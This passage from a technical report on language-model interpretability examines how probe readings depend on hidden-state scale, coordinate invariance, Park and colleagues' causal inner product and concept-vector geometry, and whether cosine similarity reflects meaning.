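Without the gain and ε, RMSNorm multiplies **h** by √d/|**h**|, so every result has length √d. LayerNorm also gives every result this length, which determines how large a reading to expect by chance. The squared dot products of a vector with d perpendicular directions of length 1 add up to its squared length, in this case d, so they average 1. The average over all possible directions is also 1. Since positive and negative values are equally common, the reading along a random direction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

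In 4,096 dimensions, the normalised hidden state has length 64, so a reading of 1 corresponds to a cosine of 1/64, or an angle of 89.1 degrees. About 16% of random directions give a higher reading.

A reading of 1 was much stronger evidence in the earlier example with 100 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, where the hidden states had a length of only about 10. The standard deviation of the reading over random directions is |**h**|/√d, which was 0.16 in that example, so a reading of 1 was more than six standard deviations from zero.

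### One threshold for all layers

Normalisation applies only to the copy of the hidden state that a layer reads. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) gives an update rule for models such as Llama 3 in which each part adds its output to the unnormalised hidden state, so the hidden state can keep growing. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that it grows exponentially with depth in every model tested, at different rates even within one model family.

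In Phi-2, the average length rises from 25.9 at layer 2 to 131.9 at layer 28, so the standard deviation of readings over random directions rises from 0.5 to 2.6. About 2.5% of random directions give a reading above 1 at layer 2, compared with about 35% at layer 28. A single threshold on raw readings would therefore be fairly strict near the start of the model and almost meaningless near the end.

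Normalising the hidden states first would remove the growth but would not give the layers a common zero. In Phi-2, the average normalised hidden states of neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.99, but those of layers 6 and 30 have a cosine of 0.24, so each layer needs its own baseline.

Some individual coordinates are far larger than these lengths suggest. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 published models on the same 5,000 texts. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, the largest value was 696,320, in a vector whose median coordinate size was 31.2. That coordinate alone would add almost 7,000 to the reading along a direction whose matching coordinate was 0.01. The largest value in Qwen3.5-27B, a model of the same size, was 167. In some families, including Qwen2.5, the largest values jump in the early layers and then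 stay high, while in Gemma they build up gradually, so no single correction for depth would suit every model.

Within one layer, lengths are usually more uniform. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compared the last token's hidden states across 5,918 question-answer pairs. After the first three layers, the standard deviation of their lengths was at most 15% of the average in all eight models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the relative spread tends to shrink as the number of dimensions grows. One unit per layer is therefore reasonable for most tokens, though the extreme tokens need separate treatment. Gemma models may also be an exception, because *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found much larger variation in most of their layers.

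When hidden states vary in length, a long one can get a higher reading than a shorter one that is better aligned with the direction. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) objects to this effect in sparse autoencoders, because normalisation discards the length before any layer uses the hidden state. *A Geometric Account* also suggests that length carries little information about concepts. Probes given only the length did hardly better than chance, and probes on hidden states of equal length did about as well as probes on the raw ones.

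### The same hidden state in seven units

Researchers use several units for readings, often without saying which. To compare them, suppose a model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and an average squared length of 40². One hidden state for "Michael" has length 45, and its dot product with the Michael direction is 9, the average for "Michael" hidden states. Hidden states for other first names have length 40 and an average dot product of 5, which serves as the baseline. Readings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.

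| Unit | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of length 1, raw hidden states | 9 − 5 | 4 |
| Difference between the group averages | 4/4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation along the direction | 4/2.24 | 1.8 |
| Average squared length set to 1 | 4/40 | 0.1 |
| Average squared length set to 4,096 | 4 × 64/40 | 6.4 |
| Each hidden state scaled to length 1 | 9/45 − 5/40 | 0.075 |
| Each hidden state scaled to length 64 | 64 × 0.075 | 4.8 |

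Marshall and colleagues use the second unit, which comes closest to the lesson's convention of 0 for no and 1 for yes. However, it fixes only the averages of the two groups. In Llama 3 8B, setting the reading to 0 or 1 did not fully control whether the model refused, but setting it to −0.5 or 1.5 came much closer to doing so.

The size of this unit also depends on the examples. Suppose adding "Michael" to a text always moves the hidden state by a distance of 4. If the movements are all parallel, their average has length 4. If half of them point 120 degrees away from the other half, they partly cancel and their average has length 2. A hidden state 4 beyond the baseline along this average would then have a reading of 2 instead of 1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in real datasets, where individual differences had similar lengths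 but their averages varied widely in length.

The standard deviation depends on how common the concept is. The value of 2.24 in the table is for a sample that is half "Michael", which makes the variance 1² + 2² = 5. If "Michael" made up only 1% of the sample, the standard deviation would be 1.08 and the same hidden state would have a reading of 3.7.

The next three rows come from the training of sparse autoencoders. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) multiply all hidden states from one place in the model by a fixed number that makes their average squared length 1. Raw lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude, so without this step every layer would need new training settings. After training, they rescale the autoencoder to accept raw hidden states. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) keeps this convention for the Gemma 3 models. Anthropic's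 Transformer Circuits Thread instead sets the average squared length to the number of dimensions, which makes readings 64 times as large in this example. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) subtracts the mean of each hidden state's coordinates, which the table assumes is zero, and then scales each hidden state separately to length 1. The last row gives the reading after RMSNorm, before the gain.

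Switching between the first five units multiplies every reading by the same number, so it doesn't affect how well the direction separates the groups. In all five, the group averages are four within-group standard deviations apart. If the readings in each group follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about 2% of each group, whether the threshold is 2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.05 or 3.2. Scaling each hidden state separately can change this percentage, because the scaling factor varies.

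### Quantities that survive a change of coordinates

Yao and colleagues sort the quantities that researchers compute by the changes of coordinates that leave them the same. They consider three kinds of change, in which A is any invertible matrix, Q a rotation or reflection, s a positive number and **t** a constant vector:

| Change | New hidden state | Quantities that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
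| Affine map | A**h** + **t** | Whether offsets are parallel; the dimension of a subspace; whether subspaces intersect |
| Similarity | sQ**h** + **t** | All of the above, and cosines between directions; perpendicularity; nearest neighbours |
| Isometry | Q**h** + **t** | All of the above, and lengths; distances; the size of an added vector |

An absolute threshold belongs in the last row because it is meaningful only once the scale is fixed. If all hidden states double in length, which is a similarity with s = 2, the reading of 4 along the direction of length 1 becomes 8 and moves from below a threshold of 5 to above it. The readings of 1 and 1.8 do not change, because the standard deviation and the difference between the group averages also double.

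If every hidden state were doubled, a linear probe's readout vector would have to be halved to keep its readings the same. A probe can therefore keep both a readout vector of length 1 and the same threshold only if the scale of the hidden states is fixed.

A model's architecture allows some changes to its weights that leave its output the same. Yao and colleagues argue that any quantity altered by such a change is not a property of the function that the model computes. They apply this to attention, which weights each earlier token by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving that of every key leaves all these dot products unchanged. But the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine of −0.6. A method called KeyDiff saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines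 with one another. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that it works, but they object to explaining its success by angles that could be different in an equivalent model. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys allow fewer such changes, but still enough to alter the cosines.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made a change of this kind in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. The result does not carry over directly to the residual stream, because RMSNorm is compatible with rotations and uniform scaling but generally not with stretching some directions more than others.

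Differences in scale also make it hard to compare steering methods, which add a multiple of a vector to the hidden states to change a model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues give several examples. Contrastive Activation Addition gives its vectors equal lengths across behaviours but not across layers, where hidden states grow. Activation Addition uses differences between hidden states without rescaling them, so a coefficient of 2 means something different in each method. Inference-Time Intervention measures the added vector in standard deviations along its direction. Wollschläger and colleagues scale an optimised refusal direction to the length of a difference between averages, so those two vectors share a unit.

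Even with vectors of length 1, the same coefficient has different effects in different layers. A coefficient of 10 adds a vector 39% as long as a typical hidden state at layer 2 of Phi-2, but only 8% as long at layer 28. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore express the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length. This fraction stays the same if all hidden states double, but the length still includes the part that hidden states have in common.

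Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one definite set of weights, so its lengths and angles are facts about the model that people actually use. In their view, these facts concern those particular weights and the training that produced them, not the function that the model computes. Anyone who wants to generalise from them has to show that the same geometry appears with other random seeds and in other training runs, which researchers rarely do. By this standard, a threshold calibrated on one layer of one model is legitimate for that layer but needs a new check whenever further training changes the weights.

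## Choosing the inner product, and a theorem that predicts a reading of 1

At the end of a language model, hidden states and unembedding vectors affect the output only through their dot products, as queries and keys do in attention. Both sets of vectors can therefore change together without changing the output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, work out how much freedom this leaves. Let **λ** be the final hidden state and **γ** an unembedding vector. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector **β**, and replace

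**γ** by A**γ** + **β**, and **λ** by A⁻ᵀ**λ**

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The new score of a token is

(A⁻ᵀ**λ**) · (A**γ** + **β**) = **λ** · **γ** + (A⁻ᵀ**λ**) · **β**

The last term is the same for every token, so softmax removes it and no probability changes.

The earlier toy model shows how this affects angles. Let A add the first coordinate of every unembedding vector to the second, and let **β** be zero. The final hidden state must then change from (2, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 2).

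| Next token | Old unembedding vector | New unembedding vector | Score, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| "raised" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| "said" | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| "flooded" | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 1, −1) | 0 |

The vectors for "raised" and "said" were perpendicular and now have a cosine of 0.71. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both versions. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary dot products between unembedding vectors to reflect meaning.

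The softmax argument for constant offsets used the dot product of a hidden state with the difference between two unembedding vectors. This dot product is safe to interpret because A and **β** cancel in it. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities, so a value of 1 for "queen" minus "king" means the model gives "queen" about 2.7 times the probability of "king". Softmax sets the unit here, so 1 has a definite meaning, unlike in the "Michael" example. But this dot product only compares two possible next words.

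### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues treat a concept as anything that can vary in the output while everything else stays the same. They specify it with pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. The order within the pairs sets the sign of the concept's direction. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change in both ways at once.

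A concept has a readout vector **b** if the difference between the two unembedding vectors of every pair is α**b**, where α is positive but may vary from pair to pair. This is weaker than the constant-offset claim, since the differences must be parallel but need not have the same length. Putting α**b** in place of the difference gives the measurement theorem:

ln (probability of "queen" / probability of "king") = α **λ** · **b**

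The reading **λ** · **b** is the same for every pair, but its effect on the relative probability of the two words depends on the pair's α. If α is 2 for "king" and "queen" and 1 for "roi" and "reine", a reading of 1 makes "queen" 7.4 times as probable as "king", but "reine" only 2.7 times as probable as "roi".

A trained probe may find a different vector. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, it could use signs of French to detect men. The vector **b** avoids this because it comes only from pairs of output words.

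The feature vector **a** comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". These should differ in how probable they make male and female words, but not in any separable concept. If the differences between the final hidden states of all such pairs point the same way, **a** is that direction. According to the intervention theorem, adding more of **a** to a final hidden state steadily raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but leaves that of "roi" relative to "king" unchanged. The reason is that

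**a**_gender · **b**_gender > 0 and **a**_gender · **b**_language = 0

These are the conditions for exact recovery again, except that the first dot product only has to be positive instead of 1.

### An inner product that turns one vector into the other

Contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, so Park and colleagues calculate **a** from **b**. To do this they need an inner product, a rule of the form **x**ᵀM**y** that defines lengths and angles. M is a symmetric matrix, and **x**ᵀM**x** is positive for every nonzero **x**. If M is the identity matrix, the rule gives the ordinary dot product. They call an inner product causal if it makes the readout vectors of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

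The readout vectors for "cat" and "happy" in the earlier example were (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Their ordinary dot product is −0.94. If M has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), their inner product is 0. Multiplying them by this M gives

M**b**_cat = (1, 0) = **a**_cat and M**b**_happy = (0.6, 0.8) = **a**_happy

Park and colleagues prove that, if there are enough separable concepts, a causal inner product maps every readout vector to a positive multiple of the feature vector for the same concept.

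Perpendicularity alone does not determine M, because it leaves one scale per concept free. For example, changing the 1.36 to 4.36 keeps the two readout vectors perpendicular but doubles the length of **b**_cat, measured by the new inner product, from 1 to 2. In 4,096 dimensions, M has about 8.4 million independent entries, and perpendicularity leaves 4,096 of them free. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these, and pick the values that give the simplest formula.

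To estimate M, they assume that knowing whether a randomly chosen word of the vocabulary is French reveals little about its gender, and likewise for other separable concepts. With their choice of scales, this gives

⟨**b**₁, **b**₂⟩ = **b**₁ᵀ Cov(**γ**)⁻¹ **b**₂

where Cov(**γ**) is the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors in the vocabulary. The result is the same for every choice of A, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors. One can get the same number by whitening: stretch and squeeze the space until the unembedding vectors have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, then take an ordinary dot product.

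Since word pairs determine only the direction of **b**, Park and colleagues set its length to 1 by convention. A reading of 1 for an output word then means the word lies one standard deviation above the average of the vocabulary.

### Gender, language and 25 other concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Their 27 concepts included verb forms, plurals, countries and their capitals, four changes of language, and common versus rare words. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. They estimated a concept's direction from all but one of its pairs, then projected the difference between the remaining pair's two words onto that direction. For 26 concepts, these differences aligned with the direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus"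 and "seats". Perhaps these pairs have too little in common to share a single direction.

Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. The exceptions formed groups of related concepts, such as the verb forms and the changes of language. Capitalisation overlapped with every change of language except French to Spanish, possibly because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters.

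The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. They suggest that the initial weights or the training process may favour unembedding vectors that vary about equally in all directions, even though the loss does not require it. The causal inner product still gave more plausible results. Under the ordinary one, word frequency overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and English to French had almost no overlap with the other changes of language. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product reflected meaning but the ordinary dot product did not. The freedom to choose A means that ordinary angles can be meaningless, but whether they are has to be tested in each model.

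The French-to-Spanish readout vector was built only from word pairs, but its readings also separated random passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones. Readings from the gender vector did not separate them.

Park and colleagues calculated the feature vector for gender as Cov(**γ**)⁻¹**b** and added multiples of it to the final hidden states of 15 contexts in which "king" was the most likely next word. After "Long live the", adding 0.1 times the vector made "Queen" the most likely next word, and 0.2 times made it "queen". At 0.4 times, "king" was no longer among the five most likely words. Adding the vector hardly changed the probability of "King" relative to "king", as the theorem predicts. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the largest multiple made "woman" the most likely word, with "queen" second. Park and colleagues added the vector just before the unembedding, so the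 experiment does not test how earlier layers use gender.

*The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation that continues this work, turns to a geometry based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This measure depends only on the output probabilities, so A and **β** cannot affect it.

### A vector for "is an animal"

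Many concepts do not come in pairs of words. For example, "dog" has no counterpart that differs only in not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines such a concept by the set of output words that have the attribute, and shows how to give its vector a length as well as a direction.

Let **g**(y) be the whitened unembedding vector of word y, measured from an origin still to be chosen. A vector **ℓ** for "animal" should raise the probability of animal words as a group when added to a hidden state, without changing the odds among them. Adding c**ℓ** changes the logarithm of the odds of "dog" against "cat" by

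c**ℓ** · (**g**(dog) − **g**(cat))

This has to be 0, so "dog" and "cat" must have the same dot product with **ℓ**. The same argument applies to "car" and "flower", whose odds should not change either. Along a direction of length 1, there are thus only two possible values, one for all animal words and one for all others. Choosing a suitable origin makes the value for the others 0. If the value for animals is then *b*, Park and colleagues give **ℓ** the length *b*. In the slides for their conference talk, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) write the resulting prediction as

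**ℓ** · **g**(y) / |**ℓ**|² = 1 for every word y with the attribute

For every word without it, the result should be 0.

Suppose the animal direction is (1, 0), with **g**(dog) = (3, 2), **g**(cat) = (3, −1) and **g**(car) = (0, 4). Then *b* is 3 and **ℓ** is (3, 0). The dot products of **g**(dog), **g**(cat) and **g**(car) with **ℓ** are 9, 9 and 0, and dividing by |**ℓ**|² = 9 gives 1, 1 and 0. The cosines of **g**(dog) and **g**(cat) with **ℓ** are 0.83 and 0.95, so the 1 in this theorem is again a scaled coordinate, not a cosine.

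The value 1 follows from the choice of the vector's length. A test can refute the prediction that all animal words have the same value, so that "dog" is exactly as much an animal as "cat", and that all other words have the value 0. The first name Michael would make a poor test because, apart from spelling variants, only one output word has that attribute, and with a single word one can always choose the length that makes the result 1.

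### Words left out of the estimate

Park and colleagues took their word sets from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories, and estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts. They used the average of all unembedding vectors as the origin, which should be close to the theoretical origin because most words lack any given attribute. They found each concept's direction with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the words in a set have a high average projection relative to their spread. They then set the vector's length to that average projection.

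This choice makes the average result for the words used in the estimate exactly 1, whether or not they have anything in common. Park and colleagues therefore tested new words, estimating each vector from 70% of a concept's words and checking the other 30%. For most noun and verb concepts in Gemma-2B, the held-out words had averages close to 1 and random words had averages close to 0. The same was true of most noun concepts in LLaMA-3-8B. After Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out averages were close to 0. The averages close to 1 therefore depend on which words belong together, and having many dimensions is not enough to produce them.

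An average of 1 can still hide large differences between words. Park and colleagues also calculated what happens in Gemma-2B when one adds the difference between two concept vectors, scaled to length 1. These are the changes in the logarithm of the odds, with their standard deviations over all pairs of words:

| Vector added | Intended change | Change that should be 0 |
|---|---|---|
| From plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | −0.06 ± 1.22 (mammal to reptile) |
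| From fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | 0.38 ± 1.54 (crystal to food) |
| From scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | −0.15 ± 1.14 (athlete to player) |

The averages in the last column are close to 0, as predicted. But a standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile typically change by a factor of about 3, up or down. In whitened coordinates, the difference between two words drawn at random from the vocabulary would have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Readings along the direction from plant to animal clearly separate plants from animals, but they vary within each group about as much as readings for arbitrary words. "Dog" and "cat" may be equally animal in theory, but the measured vectors support this only as an average over many words.

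This calculation requires running no text through the model, because the change equals the dot product of the added vector with a difference between two unembedding vectors and does not depend on the hidden state. The magnitude theorem also concerns the vectors of output words, so it does not predict a reading of 1 for the hidden state of a text about dogs, in the last layer or a middle one. Park and colleagues point out that their whitening method works only for the last layer, and they leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question. Sakata and colleagues note that the method also requires concepts that correspond to single tokens. It can't represent "Babe Ruth" as a baseball player, so it could not handle "Michael Jordan" either.

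### Parents, children and made-up categories

Since every mammal is an animal, Park and colleagues prove that the vector for "mammal" should be the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part:

**ℓ**_animal · (**ℓ**_mammal − **ℓ**_animal) = 0

For parent-child pairs of WordNet concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was indeed close to 0.

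Golechha and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that almost any categories would pass this test. For a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, whitening can make the token vectors perpendicular, say with length 1. Suppose we call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a a kind of blegg named a "lant". If the vector for "blegg" is the average (**a** + **b** + **c**)/3, its dot product with the vector **a** for "lant" is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is also 1/3. The difference is 0, so the equation holds even though the hierarchy is meaningless. The post uses the sum **a** + **b** + **c**, which would make the difference −2, but the magnitude theorem requires the average, and with the average the objection holds.

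Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its unembedding vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and got similar plots. An untrained model's random unembedding matrix gave the same geometry.

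They also found that words for joy were perpendicular to the vector for sadness, although they had expected opposites to point in opposite directions. This objection is weaker, because in the magnitude theorem a word without an attribute has a value of 0, not a negative one, so words for joy should have a value of 0 for sadness. Adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector can still move a model from sadness to joy, and subtracting it can move the model the other way.

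A reader's comment on the post suggests a simpler cause than high dimension, which is that the words used to estimate "mammal" are also used to estimate "animal". Park and colleagues work out the consequence in an appendix to the published paper. Suppose there are 100 animal words, 40 of them mammals, and their vectors are random, perpendicular and of squared length *s*. The average of the 100 animal vectors has a dot product of *s*/100 both with itself and with the average of the 40 mammal vectors. The difference between the two averages is therefore perpendicular to the animal average, only because the animal words include the mammal words.

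Park and colleagues ran three controls that bear on this objection. In the first, they replaced each parent with a random concept and got cosines far from 0. This does not answer the objection, since perpendicular vectors of equal length would also give a cosine far from 0 (−0.71). The second control is more informative. They shuffled the unembedding vectors and drew 70% of the words separately for each concept, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. The cosine moved to about −0.2, close to the −0.21 that random vectors would give in the example with 40 mammals. With the original vectors, it stayed near 0. Mammal words must therefore share something with animal words that were not used in the same estimate. The held-out words showed this too.

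The remaining control concerns sibling concepts, such as "mammal" and "bird". If both contain the vector for "animal", their cosine should be well above 0. In Gemma-2B, cosines between concepts followed their distance in WordNet, and siblings became nearly perpendicular after shuffling. The objection of Golechha and colleagues therefore rules out perpendicularity as evidence. It also rules out the finding that categories form the corners of a polytope, because the nonsense categories did too. But it does not explain the results for held-out words or the similarity between siblings.

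Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept that whitening alone can make directions look perpendicular in many dimensions, and focus on the exceptions. They applied the causal inner product to 28 contrasts between languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the remaining overlaps matched known similarities between languages. Adding the vectors systematically shifted the scores of output words but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

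Golechha and colleagues also question the use of word pairs. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over several pairs should reduce this problem, but concepts such as truthfulness and sycophancy have no obvious pairs of single words to average.

### The same geometry from word counts

The component that related words share need not come from anything specific to language models. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other. They begin with word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a single vector. The dot product of two such vectors is roughly

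ln (P(both words close together) / (P(first word) × P(second word)))

Nava and Wyart found that this quantity is higher for words that are closer in WordNet. For a small family tree of organisms, they describe its average as 1.967*e*^(−1.235*n*), where *n* is the number of steps between the two words. This formula gives 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", which are one step apart. It gives 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart through "animal", and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower", which are four steps apart.

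Nava and Wyart prove that, given such a decline, the main directions of the word vectors separate broad categories before narrow ones. The tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The strongest direction depends only on a word's level in the tree. The second separates all the plant words from all the animal words. The next two separate "bird" from "fish" and "flower" from "tree". With the fitted values, the squared readings of the seven words add up to 2.7 along the direction that separates plants from animals, and to 1.8 along the one that separates "bird" from "fish".

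Nava and Wyart confirmed this order in word2vec vectors for many trees sampled from WordNet, and then in the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. In both, the main directions matched the predicted ones much better than they did after shuffling the words. They also repeated the parent-child test on vectors built only from the fitted curve. Even without noise, the cosines were close to 0 but not exactly 0. Park and colleagues had derived exact perpendicularity from how a concept vector ought to behave, whereas word counts produce it only approximately.

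This explanation accounts for more than the high-dimension objection does, because a random matrix would not be expected to separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish. Under this explanation, the hierarchy in the vectors is real, but it comes from word statistics that any model trained to predict text is likely to absorb. Word2vec shows the same pattern without any layers, so finding it in Gemma's unembedding vectors is not evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for handling categories. The proof covers only word2vec, and how transformers acquire the same geometry during training is still unknown. Nava and Wyart also left out ambiguous words, whose meanings a transformer can distinguish by context.

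## When dot products and cosines measure similarity of meaning

So far, this report has mostly used dot products to test whether a vector carries a particular concept. Search engines use them for a different purpose, to test whether two texts or words have similar meanings.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, show how the two are connected. They took GloVe word vectors with 300 dimensions, subtracted the average, and rescaled and rotated the space until its coordinates were as statistically independent as possible. Many of the new coordinates had a recognisable meaning, which they named after the words with the highest values. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the sum of 300 products, one per coordinate. These are the largest for "ultraviolet" and "light":

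| Coordinate | "ultraviolet" | "light" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.296 |
| Chemistry | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.030 |
| Function words | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.022 |
| Boxing | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.014 |
| All 300 | | | 0.485 |

The word "light" has a fairly high value for boxing, probably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. But boxing adds almost nothing to the similarity between "light" and "ultraviolet", because the value for "ultraviolet" is so small. A reader also can't tell from the total of 0.485 that the two words' shared meaning is mainly about the spectrum.

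### Equal lengths make three measures agree

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is

|**x** − **y**|² = **x** · **x** − 2(**x** · **y**) + **y** · **y** = 2 − 2(**x** · **y**)

The dot product is also the cosine here, and the distance gets smaller as it gets larger. Ranking texts by dot product, cosine or distance therefore gives the same order. When lengths vary, each measure can prefer a different text, as it does for the query (1, 0) and these three candidates:

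| Candidate | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 3) | **3** | 0.71 | 3.61 |
| B = (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | **1** | 0.8 |
| C = (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.89 | **0.5** |

The best value in each column is in bold. If we scale every candidate to length 1, all three measures rank B first, C second and A last.

Agreement between the measures doesn't mean that they track meaning. The case for reading such a score as similarity of meaning rests on four assumptions:

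- The vectors have equal lengths, or length is irrelevant to the comparison.
- The vectors no longer contain a large component that they all share.
- No small group of coordinates dominates the score.
- Training rewarded this very score for being high on similar texts and low on dissimilar ones.

### A free scale for every coordinate

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommender models, which learn a vector for every user and every item. Training rewards these models when the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts how much the user will like the item. People often measure the similarity of two items by the cosine between their vectors, although training never involved that cosine.

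Suppose there are two items, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users, (3, 1) and (3, −1). The model predicts scores of 4 and 2 for the first user and 2 and 4 for the second. As with queries and keys, stretching a coordinate of the items and shrinking the same coordinate of the users leaves all four predictions unchanged:

| Change | Items | Users | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 0 |
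| First coordinate of items doubled | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (1.5, 1), (1.5, −1) | 0.6 |
| Second coordinate of items doubled | (1, 2), (1, −2) | (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5) | −0.6 |

The training objective determines whether training can distinguish between these rows. Steck and colleagues compare two objectives that both reward accurate predictions but penalize overfitting differently. One penalty depends only on the product of the two learned matrices. Stretching does not change this product, so the cosines are arbitrary with this penalty. In an extreme case, with as many dimensions as items, one permitted stretch gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

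The other penalty adds up the squared lengths of the user and item vectors. For the four predictions above, it is smallest when the item vectors are (√3, 1) and (√3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5. The solution is unique except for rotations, which do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. There is no obvious reason they should be, since the penalty is meant to prevent overfitting.

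Their remedies include training on the cosine itself and comparing predictions instead of learned vectors. The two users' predictions, (4, 2) and (2, 4), have a cosine of 0.8 in every row of the table.

Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but their proofs and simulations cover only linear models. Cain's change of coordinates, which preserves predictions, also altered nearest neighbours. In the digit classifier and a second image network, the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an overlap score of 0.72. This score is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists, so only one or two neighbours in ten changed, not 28% as Cain concludes.

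### Does training on unit-length vectors solve the problem?

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training objective, not the cosine. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, stretching a coordinate is no longer allowed because it would change some of the lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't solve the problem because it leaves their cosines unchanged. For example, the items (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine of 0.6 both before and after scaling.

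Bouhsine claims to prove that every stretch changes at least one vector's length, but this fails when there are few vectors, because a gain in one coordinate can cancel a loss in another. For example, when the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are scaled to length 1, every squared coordinate is 0.5. If a stretch multiplies squared first coordinates by 1.5 and halves squared second coordinates, they become 0.75 and 0.25, which still add up to 1. Both vectors keep their length, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5.

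A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this stretch, because the stretch would change its length from 1 to 1.22. Ruling out every stretch in k dimensions requires k items whose lists of squared coordinates are linearly independent. A catalogue with many more items than dimensions will almost always contain k such items, so the reply holds for most practical cases.

It does not cover the hidden states of ordinary language models. Their training loss depends on dot products between final hidden states and unembedding vectors, not on cosines between hidden states. Bouhsine accepts that cosines are unreliable for models trained on dot products, and that the problem can arise in deep networks. Removing the freedom to stretch gives the cosines definite values, but whether they reflect meaning still depends on which pairs were treated as similar in training.

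### A narrow cone and a few large coordinates

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that the hidden states of three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, lie in a narrow cone, which means they point in similar directions. In GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A high cosine by itself is therefore not evidence of similarity. If random words average 0.99, two uses of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words. To correct for this, Ethayarajh subtracted the average for random words from every result.

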